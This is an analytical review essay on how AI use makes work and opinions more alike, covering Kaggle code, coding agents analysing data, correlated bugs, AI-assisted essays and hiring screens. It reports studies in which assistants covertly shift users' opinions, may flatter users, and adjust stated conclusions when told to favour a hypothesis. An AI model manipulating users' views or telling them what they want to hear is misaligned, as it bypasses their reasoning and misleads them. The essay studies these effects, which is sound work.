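The spread of human answers is the natural target when a model stands in for people, for instance when a researcher uses it to try out a survey. For other uses, matching that spread can be an odd goal. When Parikh's students were asked to name a country, 66 percent named their own, the United States. The models named it twice in 820 answers, and their other answers were spread over Japan, France and Canada. To match the students, a chatbot with users all over the world would have to say "the United States" two times out of three. Students in Nairobi would presumably have answered differently, so one would also have to decide which people to match. When asked for a vegetable, 11 percent of the students named a tomato, which the models hardly ever did. A tomato is a fruit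 in botany but is often treated as a vegetable in cooking, so whether the models should match the students here depends on which meaning the user has in mind.

An even spread of answers suits a poet looking for an image nobody has used, but not a child learning English who asks for the name of a tree and is as likely to hear "hornbeam" as "oak". Measuring the spread also requires deciding which answers count as different. Fortier and colleagues found that base models compared hope to a light, a candle or a lighthouse. These could count as three metaphors or as one idea, and the choice changes how even the spread is.

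If one answer is best, every user should get it, and a model that varied its answers for diversity's sake would give some users a worse one. Most open-ended requests have no single best answer. Jiang and colleagues had each pair of answers to the same request judged by 25 people, who often disagreed about which was better. A company could still give everyone the answer with the highest average rating. Each user would probably be fairly content, but the range of metaphors in use would shrink, as Doshi and Hauser feared would happen with stories.

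Jiang and colleagues ask whether AI should favour efficiency and consistency or diversity and novelty, and say that the choice reflects society's deeper values. But the name "Artificial Hivemind" already implies a preference for diversity. The right amount of variety also depends on the request and the person making it. A man writing a toast for his parents' anniversary may be delighted with a river metaphor and not mind that a thousand other sons received it too. A poetry editor who has to read that metaphor in a thousand submissions has more reason to complain.

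## Code and data analysis produced with AI

Finished programs are easier to compare than fiction or emails, because researchers can measure a program's wording separately from its method. Burtch did this with 61,565 public submissions to 285 contests held between 2019 and mid-2026 on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a set of data. Everyone in a contest has the same task, so differences between tasks don't affect the comparison.

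### The number 42

Many of these programs use random numbers, for instance to split data into training and testing parts. To let others reproduce the result, a programmer picks a starting number, called a seed, which makes the program draw the same numbers every time. Almost any seed will do, but programmers have long liked 42 because it is the answer to the ultimate question of life in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

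When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about 42 percent of the submissions that set a random seed used 42 as the seed. By May 2026, 91.9 percent did. The share rose by 0.3 percentage points a month before the release and by about 1.2 points a month afterwards. Burtch's text gives the later rate as 0.92, but in his regression that figure is the increase in the rate. He also trained a program to recognise comments that a language model had probably written. Submissions with such comments were more likely to use 42, even when he compared entries by the same person and entries to the same contest.

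### Separating wording from method

Burtch first deleted the comments from each program and replaced every seed with a placeholder, so the spread of 42 as a seed couldn't affect his measures of wording or method. He measured wording by counting the words and symbols in each program, singly and in pairs, and giving less weight to those that most programs contain. He measured method using embeddings from a model trained to find code that does a similar job.

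He checked the measures on 25 test programs, which combined five prediction methods with five ways of naming variables. A larger distance means that two programs are less alike.

| Pair of test programs | Distance in wording | Distance in method |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Each measure responded mainly to what it was supposed to measure. The test was fairly easy, though, because the five methods were clearly distinct, so it doesn't show that the second measure would detect contestants settling on similar versions of one method.

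Burtch then used an interrupted time series, which fits a straight line to the period before an event and lets the line jump or change slope afterwards:

distance = a + b × t + c × after + d × (t × after).

Here t is the number of months since ChatGPT's release, and "after" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. The coefficient b is the trend before the release, c is a sudden jump at the release, and d is the change in trend afterwards. For wording, the trend before the release was flat and d was −0.0017 a month. Over the 43 months to July 2026, that adds up to a fall of about 0.07 from a starting distance of 0.78. For method, d was −0.0007 a month, which could be due to chance.

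The finding of no change in method is uncertain. Its margin of error runs from −0.0021 to +0.0006, so method could have converged as fast as wording did. Contests with a larger share of AI-written comments also had more similar methods, although this link was only half as strong as the one for wording. But Burtch's second measure, the number of independent directions in which a contest's programs differ, fell for wording and rose slightly for method, a rise that could be chance. The evidence favours convergence mostly in wording. This pattern also held among people who had competed before ChatGPT existed, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain it. Similarly, models that rewrote Reddit stories changed their style and kept their content.

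### Delegated choices

The code converged mostly in its routine parts: variable names, the choice of software libraries, and the commands for loading data and drawing charts. Commands that call a machine-learning algorithm did not converge. Burtch suggests that people converge on the choices they leave to the AI assistant. A contestant may tell the assistant which algorithm to use but rarely mentions the random seed or variable names, so the assistant makes its usual choices for those. He infers this from the results, since he did not see what contestants asked for.

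If he is right, methods should converge too when people leave the method to the assistant. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026) found some evidence of this. They asked 20 student programmers to do two tasks with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and two without. Some participants gave the assistant the whole problem. On problems with strict limits on running time or memory, the average distance between assisted solutions was 44.9 percent smaller than between unaided ones, measured with the same embedding model that Burtch used. On open-ended design tasks, such as a calendar application, there was no reliable difference.

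Only two of the strict problems had enough solutions for a direct comparison. The unaided programmers also couldn't search the web, so the effect in ordinary work may be smaller. Two experts rated 32 of the 40 assisted solutions as correct, against 18 of the 40 unaided ones. Converging on an algorithm does no harm when it is the only good one for the problem.

### Agents analysing the same data

A coding agent can do almost all of a data analysis, including choosing the method. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested whether this makes analyses alike. Their human baseline was 73 research teams that had earlier used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates had ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

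Alizadeh and colleagues gave the question to two agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each, with no memory carried over between runs. To compare methods, they drew 20 of the human teams at random. They listed 174 possible choices, such as which countries to include, and measured the overlap between two analyses as the number of choices both made divided by the number at least one made.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
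|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of analyses per team or run | 15.9 | 52.9 | 17.9 |
| Typical overlap between two analyses | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Share that included Eastern Europe | 25% | 10% | 5% |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the humans' variety of method and Claude Code exceeded it, which is true if variety means the number of analyses. But Codex's analyses were much more alike than the humans' were, and Claude Code's were about as varied as the humans'. Both agents also chose from a narrower range of countries, so most of their runs could not have shown whether immigration affects opinion differently in Eastern Europe. The agents' estimates were still close to the humans' on most outcomes, and in all three groups most estimates were too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers told the agents to favour results that supported the hypothesis,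 the instruction changed one agent's stated conclusions but hardly changed its estimates.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents answer six questions about ten years of trading in a stock-market fund. The agents disagreed over the same kinds of choices as human finance researchers, but did not try some of the approaches those researchers used. On the growth of trading volume, 95 percent of the variation in the agents' answers came from whether they measured volume in dollars or shares. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, their answers became much more alike, largely because they imitated those reports.

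The earlier disagreement had helped readers by showing that the answer depended on whether agents counted dollars or shares. If all 150 agents had counted dollars from the start, readers would have seen a solid consensus. Gao and Xiao warn that such agreement leaves "an invisible sensitivity to whichever option the models happen to share".

### Where sameness is useful

The spread of 42 as a random seed is among the most dramatic cases of convergence in the research on AI users, and it is nearly harmless. Few people lose anything when a stranger's program uses the same arbitrary seed as theirs. The convention even has a small benefit, because a programmer who keeps to it can't try fifty seeds and report the luckiest. But whether a shared seed is harmless depends on what the random numbers are for. If a program generates passwords from a seed that everyone could guess, an attacker could generate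 the same passwords.

Shared naming habits are more clearly useful. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) reports that projects on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, tend to use longer names when they show traces of AI use. In several programming languages, these projects also use more of the naming patterns already common in that language. Someone who joins such a project can read the code sooner. The case for convergence here rests on the value of saving other people effort. That case is strong when the alternatives are equally good, but weaker for a project with its own naming customs, which the assistant may keep overriding.

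It can also help for analysts to use the same rule for turning estimates into a conclusion. Suppose two teams each estimate the effect of immigration on support for six policies, and both find a clear negative effect on two of them. If one team requires a single clear effect to support the hypothesis and the other requires four, they will reach opposite conclusions from identical results only because their rules differ. Among the 73 human teams, the share of estimates that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore want analysts to vary how they design their analyses but be disciplined in how they draw conclusions. A common rule could still be bad, but readers who have the estimates can apply a different one.

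### One flaw in many programs

The most common objection to sameness in software is that one flaw could end up everywhere. This objection rests on the value judgment that a hundred programs with the same flaw are worse than a hundred with different flaws, which needs an argument. Suppose a hundred companies each run a program that has a 1 percent chance of failing badly. If the programs are unrelated, about one company will fail. If all the companies run the same code, there is a 99 percent chance that none fails and a 1 percent chance that all do. The expected number of failures is one in both cases.

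Shared flaws are worse than separate ones if a hundred failures at once do more than a hundred times the damage of one, which is often the case. When one bank's payment system breaks, its customers can use another bank, but not if every bank's system has broken. An attacker who finds the flaw in one program can use it against the rest. Shared flaws also make backups less useful. Taking the majority answer of three programs that are each wrong on 10 percent of inputs reduces the error rate to 2.8 percent if their errors are independent, but leaves it at 10 percent if they always make the same mistakes.

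Without such a reason, a shared flaw may be easier to deal with, since one warning reaches everyone who has it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) rightly treats it as insufficient to compare software, as people often do, to a single-crop field that one disease can destroy. The same question will come up about employers whose shared screening model repeatedly rejects the same applicant.

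There is good evidence that AI-written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-launch program and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs written by five coding-agent systems in three programming languages. Of a million test inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been unrelated. Many programs made the same geometry mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

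Even so, when Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. Since the human-written programs of 1986 also failed together, the experiment doesn't show that AI has made shared failure more common.

Programs can look different and still fail in the same places. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems. Letting five programs vote achieved 44 percent of the improvement that unrelated failures would have allowed, and only 24 percent when all five came from the same model. Using several companies' models therefore helps, but less than the differences in their code would suggest. Burtch's distances are also a limited measure of risk, because two contestants' programs may differ in wording and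 algorithm but still fail in the same places.

Studies have also found similarities in the security weaknesses of AI-generated code. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) compared three models on identical tasks and found the same classes of weakness in code from all three. Only three weaknesses were unique to one model. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that one model tends to repeat its weaknesses in unrelated applications, so knowing which model wrote a program helps an attacker.

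These studies tested programs as the models wrote them, but a programmer may catch the flaw before anyone uses the program. To support the objection fully, a researcher would have to find the same flaw in many programs in use, show that it is more common than in human-written programs for the same jobs, and show that the shared failure does more harm than separate failures would. The first two are measurements, but the third also depends on who relies on the programs and whether they have an alternative.

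Burtch comes closest to providing such evidence from finished work. Kaggle contestants see their scores on one part of the test data, but the final ranking uses a hidden part, so a method that fits the visible part too closely does badly at the end. Across 129 contests, severe collective drops in score were about twice as common where the submissions were most alike, though there was no link in the typical contest. He treats this as an association, since some tasks may both narrow the choice of methods and make the final score hard to predict.

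### Work without a scoreboard

Kaggle competitors have unusual reasons to vary their methods. They get quick feedback on every attempt, and they won't win with a method that everyone else is using. In Jo and Raghavan's experiment, paying for originality also kept sales pitches more varied. Programmers doing routine office work have no such incentive, and Burtch expects their methods to converge more.

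There is little direct evidence about that kind of work. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) studied 50 long-lived open-source projects at three dates between 2021 and 2026. It found no consistent rise in similarity, and in Java the newer code was less alike. But it compared pieces of code within each project, so it could not show whether different projects were becoming alike. It also measured how similar each piece was to its closest matches, which tend to be closer in a larger collection. The 2021 collection was about ten times larger than the later ones, which may account for some of the fall in similarity.

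A contest also defines success in advance, while in most jobs deciding what counts as success is part of the work. An analyst whose hospital wants shorter waiting times has to decide whether to measure the average wait, the longest wait, or the number of patients who leave before being seen. If ten hospitals leave that decision to the same assistant, all ten may end up measuring the average and not counting the patients who leave, even if their programs are correct and use ten different algorithms.

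## Opinions in essays written with AI

People writing essays on public questions put their judgements in writing, so researchers can compare what they argue with and without an assistant. An analyst who lets an assistant choose what to measure also hands over a judgement, but that one may never appear in writing. Comparing essays does not settle whether people also think more alike afterwards, or whether that would be bad.

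### Neutral essays about money

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone, while the other 55 could use a chatbot running GPT-4o-mini however they liked. The researchers counted 28 of the 55 as light users, because the chatbot had written less than 40 percent of their text, and 27 as heavy users. GPT-4o then labelled each essay's position as for, against or neutral.

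The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30 percent, for example, would rise to about 51 percent. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone. On the project's website, Abdulhai and colleagues call this a "paradox of preferences".

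Random assignment doesn't rule out selection bias in this comparison, because the heavy users chose how much to use the chatbot. Someone with no strong view about money may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. A safer comparison would be between all 55 people in the chatbot group and the 45 who wrote alone. If the light users were neutral as often as people writing alone, the rise in neutral essays for the whole chatbot group would be about 34 percent, half the published figure.

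Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's essays fail to convey what the users think. But in their questionnaires, they did not ask participants for their own answers to the essay question. The closest item was a comment box where participants could say how well the essay reflected their views.

### Conclusions that change in editing

The same paper tests a more careful way of using AI. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students each drafted an essay on self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised it. The researchers gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students' revisions changed the embeddings of their essays a little, and in many directions. The models' revisions changed the embeddings more, and all in much the same direction.

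Some edits changed the conclusion. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku to correct the grammar, it wrote that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages", which turned the student's argument against the cars into a condition for adopting them.

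The paper gives examples of such changes but doesn't count them, so it doesn't show how common they are. Its finding that even "minimal" edits change an essay a lot is also weaker than it sounds, because the prompt for those edits told the model to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length. With one embedding model, the shift for GPT-5-mini was about 0.05 after the grammar request and between 0.24 and 0.29 after the "minimal" one. Asking only for grammar is much safer, but the student's lost verdict shows that a writer should still reread the last paragraph.

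Professional judgements shift too. The researchers compared two reviews of each of about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. A detector had classed one review as human-written and the other as AI-written. The AI-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the human ones, a gap of 0.3 points, although the study's abstract reports a full point. They also mentioned reproducibility more than twice as often and said less about clarity. Differences between papers can't explain this, because both reviews were of the same paper, but the reviewers who secretly used AI may have had different standards to begin with.

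### When AI makes people sound surer

A larger experiment seems to contradict the finding about neutral essays. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political statements, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on one of these, and the participants edited it until it reflected their opinion. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were written with AI judged the writers of the AI-assisted ones to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, out of 100.

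The two results may be compatible. Röttger's writers had already taken a position, and the model was working from it, while the people writing about money could ask the chatbot a question without stating a view. An assistant that hedges when given only a topic may still strengthen an opinion that a user gives it. This is a guess, because neither team varied whether people stated a view first.

AI help can also make writers more alike in how confident they sound. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed among the least confident gained 18.3 points from AI help, while those who already seemed very confident gained only 2.6, so the standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5. Readers' impressions of different writers became more alike on 22 of the 29 traits and opinions that the researchers measured. When writers sound similarly confident, it is harder to tell which of them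 are unsure about a policy, even if none of them has changed position.

### Fewer arguments in a debate

A group of essays can also use many different arguments or only a few, whether or not the essays take the same side. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) took 195 New York Times debates in which invited writers answered a question, such as whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. They put the same questions to five models from different companies and compared the main arguments. Because the groups differed in size, they calculated how often an argument would have no match in a random sample of up to five essays that included it. If two of nine writers make the same argument, a sample of five that includes one of them has a 50% chance of leaving out the other, so the argument counts as half unique.

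By this measure, 65.3 percent of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. On cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the neurotic pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers said something similar. Others wrote about the religious meaning of purification, or traced the obsession with cleanliness to nineteenth-century social conditions and to advertising that has since exploited people's anxieties.

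The comparison exaggerates the gap. Editors who stage a debate presumably invite people who will say different things, so the writers were probably more varied than a random group of readers. The researchers also chose one representative argument for each model from several attempts, so they compared five typical answers with individual people's answers. Asking each model for a varied set of essays raised the unique share to between 45 and 82 percent. Together, the five models then produced 98.1 percent of the arguments that several humans had made, but only 67.8 percent of those that only one human had made.

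Models wrote these essays, but a user may already have her own argument. To imitate that case, the researchers gave each model a human writer's main argument, tone and background, and asked for the essay that person might write. Among essays that shared a main argument, 41.0 percent of the humans' supporting reasons were unique, compared with an average of 18.4 percent for a single model writing for different people. The humans tended to name a particular hurricane or kind of bicycle lane, while the models tended to offer general principles. A user who brings her own thesis may therefore still get much the same reasons for it as other users who argue the same thing.

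Kim and colleagues say that a more distinctive argument isn't necessarily a better one. They had six automatic evaluators compare essays, and each preferred the essays with common arguments in most debates. The rare arguments may have been worse, but the evaluators may also have favoured familiar ideas, because some were language models and others had learned from people's preferences.

### What people believe afterwards

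Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, measured the opinions in people's writing separately from the writers' own opinions. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, a third had GPT-3 suggestions that favoured social media, and a third had suggestions that criticised it. Compared with people writing alone, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The posts shifted by about half a standard deviation.

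Later in the session, participants answered a survey about their own views. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45 percent said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations in that group and by 0.19 in the other direction among users of the critical assistant. Both shifts were less than half as large as those in the posts, so an evaluator who read only the posts would have overestimated how much people had changed their minds.

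Later work by Williams-Ceci, Naaman and others, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, tested more topics on 2,582 people. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, suggestions favouring standardised tests in schools moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale in the first experiment. They also moved the opinions of the roughly 30 percent of people who accepted none of them. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier, so they could see individuals move towards the assistant's side.

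It is mostly unknown how long such shifts last. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shifts they found would probably fade, and the 2026 experiments measured only short-term effects. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites a study in which five-minute chats with a chatbot told to change people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks. In the paper's own experiment, 200 Americans advised people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. These participants then gave personal interests 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more weight than participants who had read a fixed AI text, but the difference was gone by the next task.

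### A shift in the average is not convergence

An assistant can change many people's opinions without making them more alike. Suppose four people rate a policy from 0 to 10.

| | Opinions | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 2.24 |
| Everyone moves up one point | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | 2.24 |
| Everyone moves a quarter of the way to 8 | 3.5, 5, 6.5, 8 | 5.75 | 1.68 |
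| Everyone moves one point away from the middle | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 5 | 3.16 |

Opinions converged only where everyone moved towards 8. The experiments with slanted assistants report changes in the average, which would be similar in the second and third rows. Users of Jakesch's two assistants moved in opposite directions, which shows how AI could also drive people apart.

Two studies measured the spread of opinions, and neither found them converging. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, most about policy proposals and the rest about travel. Among people who discussed policy, the standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 on an eleven-point scale, though the difference from the travel group could be due to chance. It had fallen by 0.13 when citizens earlier debated the same proposals in small groups, with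 balanced briefings and experts to question. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which would produce something like the last row of the table, but they did not test this.

All three chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' study pushed people's values in the same direction, but the researchers detected no convergence in the direction of people's values or in the advice they wrote. With only 50 people in each group, they could have missed a modest convergence. AI-assisted essays have become more alike in some respects, and assistants can change what people think, but there is still no evidence that users' own opinions are converging.

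### Choosing freely without noticing

Tomlinson's argument about free choice implies that converging opinions would not be objectionable on grounds of autonomy if people had chosen those opinions for themselves. The experiments cast doubt on whether they do. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who received the slanted suggestions in the 2026 study called them "reasonable and balanced". In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of their writing sessions. The writers had often started judging suggestions before they had worked out what they wanted to say, but they still felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

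An influence can't be objectionable just because people don't notice it, or hardly anyone would have a free opinion. Few people notice which stories their newspaper leaves out, or could say how much their parents shaped their politics. A better test is whether it worked through reasons the person would still accept after learning about the influence. Hewitt and colleagues similarly argue that influence undermines people's autonomy when it deceives them or bypasses their reasoning, while a good discussion respects their autonomy because they change their minds by recognising reasons they endorse.

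The autocomplete results are mixed on this test. The suggestions contained arguments that may have convinced some writers, but a list of the same arguments moved people less, so something besides the arguments also affected their opinions. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. A defender of free choice can say that people who knew about the bias and kept their new opinion had accepted it as their own, while a critic can say that they tried to correct for the bias and couldn't. Researchers could test this by showing people the opinion they gave weeks earlier beside the new one and asking which they stand by.

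In a study by Röttger and colleagues, writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63 percent of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. Yet when asked in general terms how acceptable it would be for AI to make their politics seem more extreme, they rated it only 35 out of 100. Warning a new group of writers about such effects did not change how often they edited the AI paragraphs or preferred them. But the warnings described what AI tends to do, and no writer saw how readers had judged their particular paragraph. Writers may have approved the text without knowing that it had the effect they disliked.

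The defence from free choice can therefore fail when influence is hidden, but that doesn't make the resulting sameness bad. It would be just as objectionable for an assistant to secretly push every user in a different direction. Sameness adds a further objection when people decide together. Naaman told Science News that moving 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. If half the voters used an assistant that leaned one way and half used one that leaned the other, the shifts would roughly cancel, while a single shared assistant would move the result. This objection holds only if the shift lasts until election day, which neither autocomplete study tested.

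### Mill on agreeing about the truth

If an assistant openly persuades everyone that antibiotics don't cure colds, hardly anyone will miss the old disagreement. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), gave the best-known reasons for thinking that something might be lost even when the influence is open and the belief is true.

Mill argued that an unpopular opinion may be true, and that people who silence it assume they can't be wrong. It may also contain a part of the truth that the accepted opinion lacks. Neither point applies when the accepted opinion is wholly true. His case then depends on the argument that people who never have to defend a true opinion come to hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth", forgetting the reasons for it and eventually much of what it means. In his chapter on individuality he added that judgement, like a muscle, improves only with use, and he complained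 that his contemporaries "now read the same things, listen to the same things".

The reply is that being right usually matters more than being able to argue. A parent who doesn't give a child antibiotics for a cold has done the right thing, even if she can't explain why. Mill accepted much of this. He expected the range of disputed questions to shrink as knowledge grew, and called that narrowing "at once inevitable and indispensable". He wanted teachers to make up for the missing opponents by having students defend what they believed, which would give them practice without anyone having to stay wrong.

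Suppose that 600 people in a town of 1,000 hold a true belief and 400 of them can say why. After using an assistant, 900 hold it and 450 can say why. The share of believers who understand their belief has fallen from two-thirds to a half, which Mill would regret, but 300 more people are right and 50 more understand why. The experiments on opinions didn't ask anyone to defend a view against an opponent, so the real numbers could be much worse. An assistant could also argue the opposing side. Kim's five models found nearly all the arguments that several humans had made, though Mill wanted people to hear objections from someone who believes them.

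It is harder to know whether the shared belief is true. Jakesch's two assistants moved people by almost the same amount towards opposite answers, which can't both be right, so agreement produced this way is not evidence for the belief. Clinical trials can test beliefs about antibiotics, but no such check exists for whether social media is good for society. Hewitt and colleagues propose comparing an assistant's influence with the influence of a fair procedure. They found that the average shifts after people talked to the models tended to match those after the citizens' discussions, and they treat this as a first reason to think the influence acceptable. They add that the models may have changed minds by quite different means, and that experts had to choose what the citizens read.

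### Conviction or better judgement

The neutral essays about money could mean that the writers had lost conviction or that their judgement had improved. "It depends" is a reasonable answer to the question, and heavy users' essays cited more statistics and expert opinion than those of people writing alone. Heavy users might have learned something, or their essays might reflect the chatbot's usual style, which would fit with their feeling that the essay wasn't in their voice. Asking for their views before and after writing would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

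| View before | Essay | View afterwards | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Neutral | Yes | The essay misrepresents the writer |
| Yes | Neutral | Unsure, and can explain why | The writer reconsidered |
| Yes | Neutral | Unsure, and can't explain why | The writer lost a conviction for no clear reason |
| Unsure | Neutral | Unsure | The essay is accurate |

A measure of neutrality gives the same score in all four cases. Only the writer who can't explain the change has clearly suffered the loss Mill feared. The writer who still believes "yes" has lost nothing herself, but she may mislead her readers. Suppose 100 people write to an official about a new road, 60 in favour and 40 against. If an assistant makes the letters of 30 supporters and 10 opponents neutral, the official counts 30 on each side, although nobody has changed their mind.

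Neutral essays could also harm people who have no opinion yet. Mill thought that a clash of opinions did little for the partisans but helped the calmer bystander who listened to both. A bystander who finds only balanced essays never hears either side argued at full strength. A teacher who sets the essay as practice in weighing evidence may be happy to get thirty neutral ones, if the students weighed the evidence themselves.

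## Employers screening applicants with the same model

When employers screen job applications with AI, the users are organizations, and their choices of whom to reject may converge. Most of the effects fall on applicants, who usually have no say in which model an employer uses.

Suppose ten employers each reject 20 percent of applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the employers' decisions are statistically independent, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten is 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million. If all ten use an identical model, they reject the same people, and 1 applicant in 5 is rejected by every employer. Each employer's rejection rate is 20 percent in both cases, so an auditor would have to follow applicants from one employer to the next to see the difference.

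### Measuring repeated rejection

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to measure this. It divides the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the decisions were independent, so a score of 1 means no more repeated failure than chance would produce. Two employers using an identical model that rejects 20 percent of applicants score 0.2/0.04 = 5, while ten score about 2 million, so scores for different numbers of employers aren't comparable.

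The study had no hiring data, so it used public records, such as US census data, to train prediction models. It counted a person as failed everywhere when every model was wrong about them. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, even though they were about equally accurate. Building on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects, and in the image tests it made shared failures less common than training from scratch did.

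Independence is also a questionable baseline, because sensible employers often agree for good reasons. Suppose 10 percent of applicants to ten employers lack a licence that the job legally requires. Every employer rejects them, and rejects 1 in 9 of the others at random. Each employer still rejects 20 percent of applicants, but 10 percent of applicants are rejected by all ten, nearly a million times the rate expected if the decisions were independent, even though the employers share no model. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues accept this point, citing would-be lawyers who haven't passed the bar exam, and say that how to interpret the score in hiring is likely to depend on values.

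### Four million real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence about real employers. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that had applicants play online games and used machine learning models, not language models, to compare their play with that of an employer's existing staff. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the models recommended against 41.8 percent of applications. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent were rejected for all four, and of those who applied to ten, 4 percent were rejected for all ten. If every position had rejected people independently at the average rate, those shares would have been roughly 3 percent and 0.02 percent.

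Few people had applied to two employers that used exactly the same model. But pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days, and models that weighted those results similarly produced similar decisions. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models, and even the least successful applicant passed 52 of them. So whether people were rejected everywhere depended partly on how widely they applied. Someone choosing among the kinds of jobs that similar applicants apply for would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 1 in 1,000, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

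The researchers also reanalysed an experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejections there were as common as they would be if the companies had decided independently, so the researchers suggest that the excess in the pymetrics study may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor. But the experimenters had designed the fictitious applicants to be equally appealing to each employer, which weakens the comparison because employers had little difference in merit to agree about. Real applicants differ, and the pymetrics study didn't test whether the people rejected would have done the jobs badly.

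### How often language models agree

The evidence on language models comes from simulated hiring. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) first tested models on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one large test, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers tempt anyone, which may explain part of this. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies made them.

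The researchers then had 20 models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top-scoring quarter of applicants. If 20 firms picked at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. But all the firms in a simulated market were filling the same job, so an unsuitable applicant was unsuitable for every firm.

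*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models before and after the tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. Each model chose between two applicants for a vacancy, and an applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. Tuning raised the excluded share from 5.6 to 17.3 percent, compared with about 1 percent if each model had chosen by coin toss. Much of the new agreement seems to be about merit, since measures of how well an applicant matched the vacancy explained 16.5 percent of the variation in the tuned models' choices, up from 9.3 percent before tuning. "Excluded" is also a strong word for losing to one particular rival, since the applicant would face different rivals for other vacancies.

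Merit can't explain the age gap, because the researchers gave the same applicants different names and graduation dates. Of the older versions, 20.1 percent were excluded, compared with 14.5 percent of the younger ones. Tuning made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants.

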